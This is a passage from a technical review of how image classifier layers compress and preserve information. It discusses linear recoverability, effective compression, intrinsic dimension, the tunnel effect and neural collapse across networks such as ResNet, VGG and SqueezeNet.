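They then use 40,000 of these patches to fit a linear decoder, which predicts every value in the patch as a weighted sum of the layer's outputs plus a constant. The best weights come from an exact formula, so the result doesn't depend on how well a training run went. On the remaining 8,000 patches they calculate

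R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches)

A recoverability of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than guessing the average patch. Suppose a patch has two independent values, with variances of 9 and 1, and the layer outputs only one of them. Recoverability is 0.9 if it outputs the first value and 0.1 if it outputs the second, although the layer is equally wide in both cases.

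The researchers repeat the measurement on the same patches with two other sets of weights of the same shape. One set is random, as at the start of training. They train the other set together with the decoder, only to reconstruct the patches, which indicates how much information a layer of that width could keep. In nearly every layer, these reconstruction weights gave better reconstructions than both the classifier's own weights and the random ones, so most layers lose more information than their width requires.

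Taking more patches from fewer photographs changed the scores by about 0.01 at most. The measurements cover only convolutional layers, so they don't include VGG16's step from 25,088 values to 4,096.

### Effective compression

The nominal ratio d / C_out overstates compression when the values in a patch vary together. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the patches vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Spiridonov and colleagues define effective compression as k₉₈ / C_out, where k₉₈ is the number of these directions needed to cover 98% of the variance.

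*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, in which one stage has four blocks of the same design, each with a 3 × 3 convolution from 128 channels to 128. Each convolution takes in 1,152 values per patch and outputs 128, for a nominal ratio of 9.

| Block | Directions holding 98% of the variance | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
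| First | about 880 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | about 450 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | about 870 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | about 970 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer loses much less than the others, and its input patches vary in about half as many directions. Neither width nor the nominal ratio can explain the smaller loss.

The same relationship holds across whole networks. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 in GoogLeNet to −0.91, excluding AlexNet, which has too few layers. Effective compression predicted recoverability better than the nominal ratio did in every network. In ResNet-18, the correlation for the nominal ratio was only −0.34, which could easily be due to chance.

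Depth correlated with recoverability more strongly than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet (−0.81). But in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where layers of different shapes alternate, depth predicted very little (−0.28 and −0.18). Effective compression is the most consistent predictor, though not always the strongest.

Part of this relationship is mathematically unavoidable. A linear decoder that receives C_out numbers can only produce patches that vary in C_out directions, so it can never recover more variance than the C_out largest principal components contain. It can recover almost all the variance if 98% of it lies in fewer than C_out directions, but must lose some if that 98% is spread over many more. This limit is the same for trained and random weights.

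Effective compression also does not measure how evenly the variance is spread. A layer with two outputs whose input varies in four directions can preserve at most 50% of the variance if each direction has 25%, but up to 90% if the shares are 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The effective compression is 2 in both cases, because it takes all four directions to reach 98% of the variance.

### Reducing, filtering and expanding

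A typical ResNet-50 block contains three convolutions. In the stage with the four layers above, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces 512 channels to 128, the 3 × 3 convolution works on those 128, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them back to 512.

| Layer in the block | Nominal ratio | Recoverability across ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, reduces the channels | 4 | 0.84 at first, falling with depth |
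| 3 × 3, keeps the number of channels | 9 | Falls with depth, to between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| 1 × 1, expands the channels | 0.25 | About 1 at every depth |

The 3 × 3 convolution therefore has the highest compression ratio, but the layer before it is the one that reduces the number of channels.

In seven of the nine networks, the recoverability of layers with filters larger than 1 × 1 fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

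As expected, ResNet-50's expanding layers lose almost nothing. They have no activation function of their own, because the ReLU comes after the skip connection, and a linear map from 128 values to 512 can normally be undone. MobileNetV2's expanding layers do apply a form of ReLU, but Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) explain in *MobileNetV2* why this can be harmless in a wide layer. They used random weights to map a flat spiral into spaces of different dimensions, applied ReLU and projected the result back. Parts of the spiral collapsed onto each other when the space had two or three dimensions, but the points stayed apart when it had 15 to 30.

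This is because one channel may keep a value that another sets to zero. If one channel outputs ReLU(x) and a second outputs ReLU(−x), subtracting the second from the first gives back x. A narrow layer has fewer spare channels for this, so Sandler and colleagues left the activation function out of MobileNetV2's narrow layers. Putting it back lowered performance by several per cent.

SqueezeNet comes closest to what the narrow-layer claim assumes. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight blocks, each starting with a 1 × 1 "squeeze" layer of 16 to 64 channels. The expanding layers that follow have eight times as many channels in total. The standard version has no skip connections, so everything the network uses must pass through the squeeze layers.

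### What training changes

Effective compression can't show where learning took place, because it is calculated from a layer's input patches and number of channels, not from the layer's weights. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones leaves its effective compression unchanged.

Spiridonov and colleagues define a layer's learning-attributed recoverability as its recoverability with trained weights minus its recoverability with random weights. Besides the nine ImageNet networks, they measured VGG16 and ResNet-18, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a total of 13 trained models. Averaged over layers, the difference was negative in 10 of the 13, so trained weights usually preserved slightly less of the input than random ones. The three exceptions were all versions of ResNet-18.

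The averages are mostly small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers treat values within about 0.01 of zero as small enough that a different decoder could change them. By that standard, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet show no clear average effect.

SqueezeNet's average difference is only −0.006, but the typical difference in a single layer (the root mean square) is 0.141, the largest of any network in the study. Its trained squeeze layers preserved more than random ones, by 0.167 on average, while its trained 3 × 3 convolutions preserved less, by 0.130.

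SqueezeNet's narrow layers pass on more of the input's variance after training than with random weights, which is the study's best evidence for the narrow-layer claim. But its 3 × 3 convolutions preserved less than their random baseline, by almost as much, so training clearly shaped them too. Training also doesn't make narrow layers preserve more in every network. In DenseNet121, the layers that reduce the number of channels preserved 0.059 less than random ones, and the spatial convolutions preserved 0.037 more.

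The comparison also misses some effects of training. When the researchers give one layer random weights, its input patches still come from the trained layers before it. If those layers have learned to produce simpler patches, both versions of the layer benefit, so the difference between them doesn't reflect that benefit.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, for example, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. In ResNet-18, the two values were 0.93 and 0.49. Averaged over the layers of VGG16, recoverability was lower on CIFAR-100 by 0.124 with trained weights and by 0.123 with random ones. The choice of task thus changed the patches reaching the deep layers but barely changed how those layers' own weights processed them. Earlier training probably left less variation to preserve when there were only ten classes to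 tell apart.

When all the layers are random, the differences can accumulate. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained decoders to reconstruct whole photographs from a trained VGG16 and from one with entirely random weights. The random network gave better reconstructions, and its advantage grew with depth. They found hardly any difference at the third convolution of AlexNet, the network with the largest average loss in the patch measurements. Their results don't have to agree with the patch measurements, which test a single layer with a linear decoder, because they used a nonlinear decoder and followed the image through many layers.

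### Copying one property at a time

Trained weights differ from random ones in many ways. Spiridonov and colleagues separate these differences by starting with random weights and copying a single property from the trained layer.

Two of these properties come from the singular value decomposition, which splits any weight matrix into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

Vᵀ picks out directions in the input patch, Σ multiplies each by a factor, and U distributes the results over the output channels. The columns of U and V are the singular vectors, and the factors in Σ are the singular values, which together form the spectrum. The researchers combine either the trained vectors with a random layer's spectrum or the trained spectrum with random vectors.

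Another control copies the trained network's activation sparsity, meaning how rarely each channel gives a nonzero output. The researchers keep the random weights but shift each channel's offset until the channel is active as often as its trained counterpart. A channel that is active for only 10% of patches outputs zero for the other 90%, so it can't help a decoder tell those patches apart.

The table gives the average change in recoverability compared with fully random weights.

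| Network | All trained weights | Singular vectors only | Spectrum only | Sparsity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet-18 | +0.006 | +0.045 | −0.011 | −0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.043 | +0.019 | −0.017 | −0.044 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.002 | +0.006 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| SqueezeNet | −0.006 | +0.024 | −0.017 | −0.027 |
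| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.010 | +0.035 | −0.010 | −0.037 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.008 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | −0.011 | +0.049 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | −0.012 | +0.071 | −0.039 | −0.069 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | +0.035 | +0.083 | −0.019 | −0.039 |

Copying the singular vectors raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models, while copying the spectrum or the sparsity lowered it in all 13. In ResNet-50, these effects nearly cancel, which helps explain how trained weights can look no different from random ones on average.

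*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) offers a plausible explanation for the effect of the singular vectors. They studied scattering networks, whose spatial filters are fixed in advance, so training only determines how to combine channels. The learned weights responded mainly to directions in which the layer's input varied a lot, especially in the early layers. Weights aligned with those directions preserve more variance than weights aligned with random ones.

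Guth and colleagues also found that training amplifies only some of these directions. In one layer with 128 channels, they could restrict the weights to about 30 directions without reducing accuracy. Training had therefore produced a narrow bottleneck that can't be detected from the layer's width.

A spectrum dominated by a few directions lowers recoverability only because of the activation function. A linear decoder could otherwise undo any stretching by a nonzero factor. With ReLU, the dominant directions largely determine which outputs become zero, which probably makes the weaker directions harder to recover. Copying the spectrum changed MobileNetV2's recoverability by only 0.001, which fits this explanation because its narrow layers have no activation function and its expanding layers have spare channels.

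No single property accounts for the difference between trained and random weights in all nine networks. Spiridonov and colleagues count a control as explaining the difference in a network if it removes at least half of the squared difference, summed over the layers. Sparsity met this threshold in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the singular vectors met it in MobileNetV2, and the scale and shift of batch normalisation met it in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. No control met it in the other four networks. The researchers tried up to eight controls per network, so some of these results may be due to chance.

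In SqueezeNet, the singular vectors explain essentially all of the difference in the squeeze layers, while sparsity explains 89% of it in the 3 × 3 convolutions. Training seems to have aligned the narrow layers with high-variance directions and made the channels of the wider layers more selective. The first change raises recoverability and the second lowers it, so the score doesn't show which layer learned more.

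### Variance, bits and labels

Recoverability also depends on the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the set of predictors that someone is able to use. If a linear decoder predicts an input X from a layer's output Z with errors that follow a fixed normal distribution, the usable information is

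I_V(Z → X) = R² × (total variance of X)

where V is the set of allowed predictors. Recoverability is therefore this usable information as a share of the total variance. Like a linear probe's accuracy, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. A low score may reflect the decoder's limits and not a loss of information.

Spiridonov and colleagues checked this by adding a small neural network to the decoder in 20 layers, with each of the three kinds of weights. Making the decoder wider brought practically no improvement where effective compression was below 1, but it often helped at true bottlenecks, so the scores reported there are lower limits. The difference between trained and random weights kept its sign in 18 of the 20 layers and typically changed by 0.010.

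Even a perfect decoder would not measure information in bits. Suppose an input varies in three independent directions, with variances of 100, 1 and 1. One layer outputs the first direction and another outputs the other two, and each output has noise with a variance of 0.01. Each direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + variance/noise) bits.

| Layer outputs | Information about the input, in bits | Recoverability |
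|---|---|---|
| The direction with variance 100 | 6.64 | 0.98 |
| The two directions with variance 1 | 6.66 | 0.02 |

The second layer has slightly more information but almost no recoverability. Spiridonov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled the patches of four ResNet-18 layers as normally distributed, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. In all three layers after the first, the trained filters carried fewer bits than random ones, for example 206 against 261. But in two of those layers, the trained filters had higher recoverability when there was little noise.

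Another test, on tiny black-and-white patches, compared encoders trained on a classification task with random encoders. The linear decoder and the exact information gave the same ranking in only 68% of pairs when used to judge which encoder preserved more. This test is the closest to the comparison of trained and random ImageNet layers, so the negative average in 10 of 13 models is weak evidence that trained layers keep less information.

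The biggest gap in the evidence for the narrow-layer claim is that the calculation doesn't use the image labels. A layer can preserve nearly all the variance and still lose information the network needs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to compute two features of its input perfectly, one easy and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A later step that erased the hard feature could still have a recoverability of about 0.95, although it would destroy one of the network's two answers.

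*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2020) compares a measure related to effective compression with how accurately linear probes predict the labels from each layer's output. The measure, saturation, is the number of principal components needed to hold a chosen share of the variance in a layer's output, divided by the layer's width. A low value means that the output uses only a small part of the available space. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a run of layers with high saturation was followed by a run with low saturation, and the probes became more accurate only over the first run.

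Richter and colleagues then removed the low-saturation layers, whose output filled the smallest part of their width, from the end of a VGG19 and retrained the shortened network. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.4%, while its parameters fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million. The removed layers had been adding nothing to the classification. When the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the low-saturation layers in ResNet-18 were at the start of the network instead.

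## Where image classifiers become separable and where they become low-dimensional

A network's lowest-dimensional layers come after those where the classes become separable, if the layers that Richter and colleagues removed from VGG19 are typical. Checking this requires measuring, at every layer, how many dimensions the representations occupy and how accurately a linear probe predicts the label.

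### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

Principal component analysis measures how many linear directions a set varies in, so it overstates the dimension of a curved set. A spiral drawn on paper varies in two directions, but its intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimate this number from the distances between representations. For each image i, they find the two images with the most similar representations and divide the larger distance by the smaller one to get a ratio μ_i. If the representations lie on a set with d dimensions, the ratio exceeds a number m with probability

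P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In a plane this happens for a quarter of them, and in ten dimensions for about one in a thousand. With N images, the most likely dimension is

d = N / Σ ln μ_i

The method works on curved sets as long as the points are about equally dense out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. Estimates above about 20 tend to be too low, so they are best read as lower limits.

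Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven classes and measuring each class separately. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20% to 40% of the network's depth, then fell steadily to about ten at the output. The layers have hundreds to hundreds of thousands of units. In VGG16, the dimension was still rising after the number of units had begun to fall, so the dimension doesn't simply follow layer width.

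Training produced this shape, since the intrinsic dimension stayed almost flat from layer to layer in an untrained VGG16. Counting principal components did not reveal this difference, because the number needed to cover 90% of the variance followed a similar curve in the trained and untrained networks. In the last hidden layer of the trained network, that number was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18. Spiridonov and colleagues' effective compression also counts principal components, so it could miss the same kind of change.

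### Test accuracy and shuffled labels

Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension of the representations in the last hidden layer, using about 2,000 training images from all the classes. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and had a correlation of 0.94 with the networks' top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The layer's width doesn't explain these differences, since the ResNets with 2,048 units in that layer had lower dimensions than the ResNets with 512.

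A correlation across 14 networks can't show that a low dimension makes a network more accurate, since the more accurate networks also differ in depth and design. When Ansuini and colleagues tracked a VGG16 during training on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer fell at first and then slowly rose, without much overfitting. So within a single training run, a lower dimension doesn't always mean a better network.

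Their control with shuffled labels is more informative. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST twice, once with the correct labels and once with labels assigned at random. The second network fitted its training images perfectly but could not learn anything that would apply to new ones. With correct labels, the dimension fell towards the output. With shuffled labels, it grew over the second half of the network and almost reached the limit of ten set by the number of output units. Both networks narrow in the same way, from 1,600 values to 128 and then 10, so narrowing alone doesn't lower the dimension, and the labels must also follow a pattern that the network can learn.

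A low dimension can also have nothing to do with learning. Ansuini and colleagues brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the data along one direction and lowered the dimension of the raw images from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the brightened images was still about 98% accurate, and its early layers raised the dimension again. Looking for learned structure where the dimension is lowest could therefore lead to the raw images, which the network has not yet processed.

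### Why the dimension rises first

A small example shows why a network might need to add dimensions before it can reduce them. Suppose the input is a single number, equal to −1 or 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. No single threshold separates the classes. A layer with two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), maps the cats to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the dogs to (0, 0), and a straight line now separates them. One ReLU unit could not do this, because its output either never falls or never rises as x grows.

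The separation comes from the ReLU, because only a layer's activation function can make classes linearly separable. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer's weights and offsets leave linear separability unchanged if they map different inputs to different outputs. A map that merges inputs can't create separability either, because if the boundary v·z = c separates the classes after the step z = Wx + b, then the boundary (Wᵀv)·x = c − v·b already separated them before it. Squeezing representations through a narrow set of weights therefore never makes classes linearly separable.

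In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues found the same rise and fall in dimension as Ansuini and colleagues. They studied a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that early layers generate features and later layers select the useful ones. ReLU raised the dimension by a factor of 1.16 on average, while most of the reduction happened when a layer applied its weights.

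Part of the pattern was there before training. In the untrained networks, convolutions tended to raise the dimension measured between close neighbours, and fully connected layers tended to lower it. Training raised this dimension slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the late ones. Over larger distances, however, training raised the dimension in every layer of the ResNet, though it still rose and then fell with depth.

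To explain the later fall, Recanatesi and colleagues turn to the randomness of the training batches, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had done for information. They model a network with one hidden layer and treat the randomness as noise of variance σ² on the output weights. On average, the loss then becomes

L + σ² Σ h_j²

where L is the loss without noise and the sum runs over all the hidden values h_j for all the training images. Suppose a hidden layer has the values 3 and 4 for some image, and the output uses only the first. The penalty is 25σ². Setting the second value to zero reduces it to 9σ² and leaves the answer unchanged. Training therefore tends to remove directions that the output doesn't use, and to keep extra directions only where they help separate the classes.

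The model assumes that noise is independent from weight to weight, which is not true of real batch noise. Saxe and colleagues also saw tanh layers compress without any batch noise, though they measured binned information, not dimension. But Recanatesi and colleagues confirmed one of the model's predictions. They trained a seven-layer network with 200 units per layer on Fashion-MNIST, and the dimension fell more steeply with depth when they added noise to the weights.

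That network also shows that the dimension can fall where the width stays constant. When Recanatesi and colleagues doubled the size of the intermediate layers in their convolutional network, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the dimension of each layer hardly changed.

### The extractor and the tunnel

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) measured where the classes become separable, which neither of the other two groups did. They attached a linear probe to every layer and divided the network at the first layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers the tunnel.

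| Network | Images | First layer at 95% of final accuracy | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is sharp in VGG19 but not in ResNet-34, where raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves it by nine layers on CIFAR-10.

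Masarczyk and colleagues also measured each layer's numerical rank, which they defined as the number of directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance in any direction. In the dense network and VGG19, the rank fell steeply in the tunnel, to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Images of the same class moved closer together while the centres of the classes moved apart. In ResNet-34, the rank stayed higher and jumped at layer 29, near the end of a group of residual layers. Removing the skip connections eliminated the jump.

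Width can't account for the split in the dense network, because every hidden layer has 1,024 units. Weight decay can produce low-rank layers, but Masarczyk and colleagues trained this network without it. Whether width could explain the split in VGG19 depends on how one measures it. The extractor ends at a layer with 256 channels, and most of the tunnel's convolutions have 512, so the tunnel is wider by channel count. But pooling shrinks each channel's grid, and the total number of values per layer falls from 16,384 at the end of the extractor to 2,048 in the last convolutions.

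Making a network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. In dense networks of different depths, the extractor always ended at about the fourth layer. Making the layers wider tended to shorten the extractor slightly. VGG19 needed eight layers to reach the threshold with a quarter of the usual number of channels, and seven with the usual number or twice as many. ResNet-34 didn't follow the trend, needing 24, 20 and 24 layers at those three widths.

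The length of the extractor depended more on the number of classes than on the number of images. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the extractor took up six layers with three classes and seven with five or ten. On CIFAR-100, it took up eight layers with 30 or 50 classes and nine with 100. CINIC-10 has ten classes and several times as many images as CIFAR-10, but VGG19's extractor was the same length on both.

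### Small weight changes that the network needs

The tunnel forms very early in training. In VGG19, the rank of the deep layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. After that, the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. A probe could already predict the label from the extractor's output, so the network might not need those small changes.

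When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance deteriorated badly. They leave the explanation open, but probing and resetting test different things. Probing a layer involves training a new classifier for it, while a network with a reset tunnel keeps its old output layer. That output layer probably needs the classes arranged as the trained tunnel arranged them, even if the tunnel adds little information that a new classifier could use. Resetting a whole run of layers is also a more drastic change than resetting one.

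Masarczyk and colleagues also swapped tunnels between tasks. They trained VGG19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. On the first task, the first network's extractor scored 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second network's tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses in the same way whatever the task. But the second tunnel had started from the first one's trained weights, so the two still shared whatever they had learned from the first task. A reset removes that shared learning as well. The swap also failed when the second task had fewer classes than the first. A tunnel trained on seven classes and then on three lowered accuracy on the original seven.

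*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exchange with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. With the second tunnel, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38% for 32 × 32 pixel images and from 74% to 54% for 224 × 224 pixel images. In this network, the layers after the point where the classes become nearly separable had learned something specific to the task.

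### What the tunnel loses for other tasks

Compression makes a network harder to reuse on new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained probes at each layer to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel. It then fell through the tunnel roughly in step with the rank, possibly because compression removes directions that don't help separate ships from horses but would help recognise a flower.

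Harun and colleagues tested how general this is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network and each of eight unfamiliar image sets, they compared the probe at the last hidden layer with the best probe at any layer. If the best probe reaches 80% accuracy and the one at the last hidden layer reaches 60%, the network has retained 75% of its performance. Averaged over the image sets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, which counts as a strong tunnel, and four had practically no tunnel.

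They then looked for the causes by comparing pairs of networks, among them VGG-type networks whose fully connected hidden layers they had replaced with average pooling:

| Change | Retained without the change | Retained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on randomly cropped and flipped images | 64% | 78% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps of a VGG-type network | 65% | 84% |
| 17 layers in place of 11 in a VGG-type network | 89% | 69% |
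| ResNet-34 in place of an 11-layer VGG-type network | 87% | 63% |

The last comparison is meant to show the effect of more parameters per training image, but the two networks also differ in depth and design. The number of classes had the largest effect in a joint analysis of all the factors. With the total fixed at 10,000 images, training on 100 classes produced a much weaker tunnel than 10 classes did. Adding more images per class made less difference.

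The second row is the only comparison here where layer size clearly mattered. Without the first two pooling steps, later layers have up to 16 times as many values, and the networks retained more. Removing the pooling also changes how much of the image each filter covers, so size may not be the whole reason. If smaller layers do strengthen the tunnel, they do so by losing features that other tasks could have used, so this effect is a weak reason to study them.

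Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor gets longer as the training images become more diverse, until it takes up the whole network. Most of the evidence for long tunnels comes from small images in ten or 100 classes.

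In one of their examples, the extractor and tunnel also overlap. In a 17-layer VGG-type network trained on 32 × 32 pixel images, accuracy on unfamiliar classes began to fall after layer 9, but probes for the classes the network was trained on didn't reach 95% of final accuracy until layer 14. From layer 10 to layer 14, the network was still making its own classes easier to separate while losing features that would have helped with others.

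### Neural collapse

The fall in rank to about the number of classes resembles neural collapse, a pattern that appears in the last hidden layer late in training. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, list its four parts. The representations of each class move closer to their average. The class averages spread out so that every pair is equally far apart. The output layer's weights line up with these averages, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

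This arrangement fixes the number of dimensions. Two points lie on a line, three equally distant points form a triangle in a plane, and K equally distant points span K − 1 dimensions. For ten classes that is nine, which is close to the rank at the end of the tunnel, and it is the same whether the layer has 50 units or 5,000. A fully collapsed layer is low-dimensional because there are few classes, and its rank doesn't depend on how hard those classes are to tell apart.

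The pattern can start well before the last hidden layer. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) reports that Rangamani and colleagues found similar geometry in several of the final layers, and could replace those layers with fixed, evenly spread ones while losing very little accuracy. Together with the reset result, this suggests that the final layers need to produce the right arrangement, but that the arrangement is simple enough to specify without training them.

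Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect the shrinking of classes to the compression phase. They add a little noise to the last hidden layer T and prove that

I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / 2σ²

The left side is the superfluous information from Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound, which is the information the layer keeps about the image beyond its label. V is the average variance within a class, after scaling the layer so that its longest representation has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on that scale. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 7.2 bits to 0.7 bits. The formula has no term for the number of units.

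They use the same variance to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training images early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. For an idealised network trained with learning rate η and weight decay λ, they derive the number of steps that suffices for each stage:

fitting the training images: about (1/η) log(1/ε₁)

collapse within classes: about (1/λη) log(1/ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors one is willing to accept. With λ = 0.01, the second number is about 100 times the first if the other terms are similar. In experiments on MNIST with hidden layers of 200 units each, stronger weight decay made the classes shrink sooner, and accuracy on new images rose at about the same time. Estimates of the superfluous information fell too, though some of them were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

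The derivation shows that long training is sufficient for collapse, but doesn't prove that collapse has to come late. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the clusters began to form while the network was still only memorising. Networks can also be accurate on new images without collapse. Han and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty against clustering, and these generalised just as well as networks trained without it. A network can collapse its training images perfectly and still send new images to the wrong clusters, like the encoder that memorised its labels.

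### How many neurons one has to read

A layer with few dimensions might still be hard to interpret if its information about the label is scattered over many neurons. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, ask how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of label information. They split the information I(T;Y) into pieces Π_α. Some pieces are available from a single neuron, and others only from a combination. If m_α is the smallest number of neurons that gives access to piece α, the representational complexity is

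C = Σ Π_α m_α / I(T;Y)

With one neuron per class, C is 1. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is strongly active, neither neuron is very useful alone, and C is close to 2.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with three hidden layers of five neurons, each neuron limited to eight output values so that the information is well defined. C fell during training and from each hidden layer to the next. Width can't explain the drop between layers, since all three have the same number of neurons. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, C in the small final layers stayed level at first and then fell to nearly 1.

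In the Bernstein Network's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), Ehrlich describes this as information being distributed over fewer neurons towards the output. C measures something slightly different. A low C means that a researcher can get label information by reading neurons one at a time. If every neuron in a layer held a complete copy of the label, the information would be spread over all of them, but C would still be 1 because reading any one neuron would be enough to get the label.

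The ordering of the layers also depends on the measure. A related measure from Reing and colleagues and an estimate of intrinsic dimension both fell at some stage of training, but neither put the three layers in a consistent order. The full calculation is practical only for tiny layers, because the number of possible kinds of piece rises from 7,579 with five neurons to more than 7.8 million with six.

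### Separable first, lowest-dimensional later

If the classes are separable before the dimension reaches its minimum, removing the low-dimensional end of a network should do little harm. Sciandra and colleagues do this during training. After every epoch, they divide within-class variance by between-class variance at each layer and compare this ratio with its value after the first epoch. They count layers where the ratio has fallen as part of the classifier. Once these labels have not changed for 15 epochs, they remove the later layers, attach a new linear output layer and continue training.

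Over 21 combinations of networks and image sets, this method removed between 35% and 94% of the parameters. The shortened networks did slightly better on average than the full ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cutting too early hurt performance, even when a larger new output layer gave the shortened network more parameters. The method always treats the last layer as part of the classifier, so finding a place to cut doesn't prove that a network has a tunnel. The fact that the networks kept their accuracy after such large cuts is better evidence of a tunnel.

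Classes become separable before the rank reaches its minimum, and this order is clearest in the dense network and VGG19. On CIFAR-10, their classes are nearly separable about a third of the way through, and the rank is lowest in the layers after that. Ansuini and colleagues found the highest intrinsic dimension in VGG networks at about the same depth, although they used different images. The order is less clear in ResNet-34, where classes become separable more than halfway through and the rank rises as well as falls. In networks trained on many varied classes, separability may keep improving almost to the end, leaving little or no tunnel where the dimension could reach its minimum.

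A researcher who wants to know how a classifier tells its classes apart is therefore better off starting with the layers where probe accuracy is still rising. In networks with a long tunnel, the lowest-dimensional layers mostly show which classes the network distinguishes, and much of the information it used to distinguish them may already be gone.

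## Low-dimensional layers produced by weight decay

Classifiers tend to have their lowest-dimensional layers near the end, where the output only has to distinguish a few classes. But a network can also become low-dimensional in the middle and then expand again, even if every hidden layer has the same number of units. One explanation for these bottlenecks, which nobody designed, is weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. Training then minimises

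C(f) + λ‖θ‖²

where f is the function the network computes, C(f) is its error on the training data, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and offsets, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Many settings of the weights θ compute the same function f, and weight decay favours those with the smallest norm. Weight decay therefore penalises the function through its representation cost R(f; L), the smallest ‖θ‖² with which a network of L layers can compute f.

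### Bottleneck rank

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, asked which functions have a low representation cost in very deep networks. His answer uses the bottleneck rank of f, which is the smallest k for which

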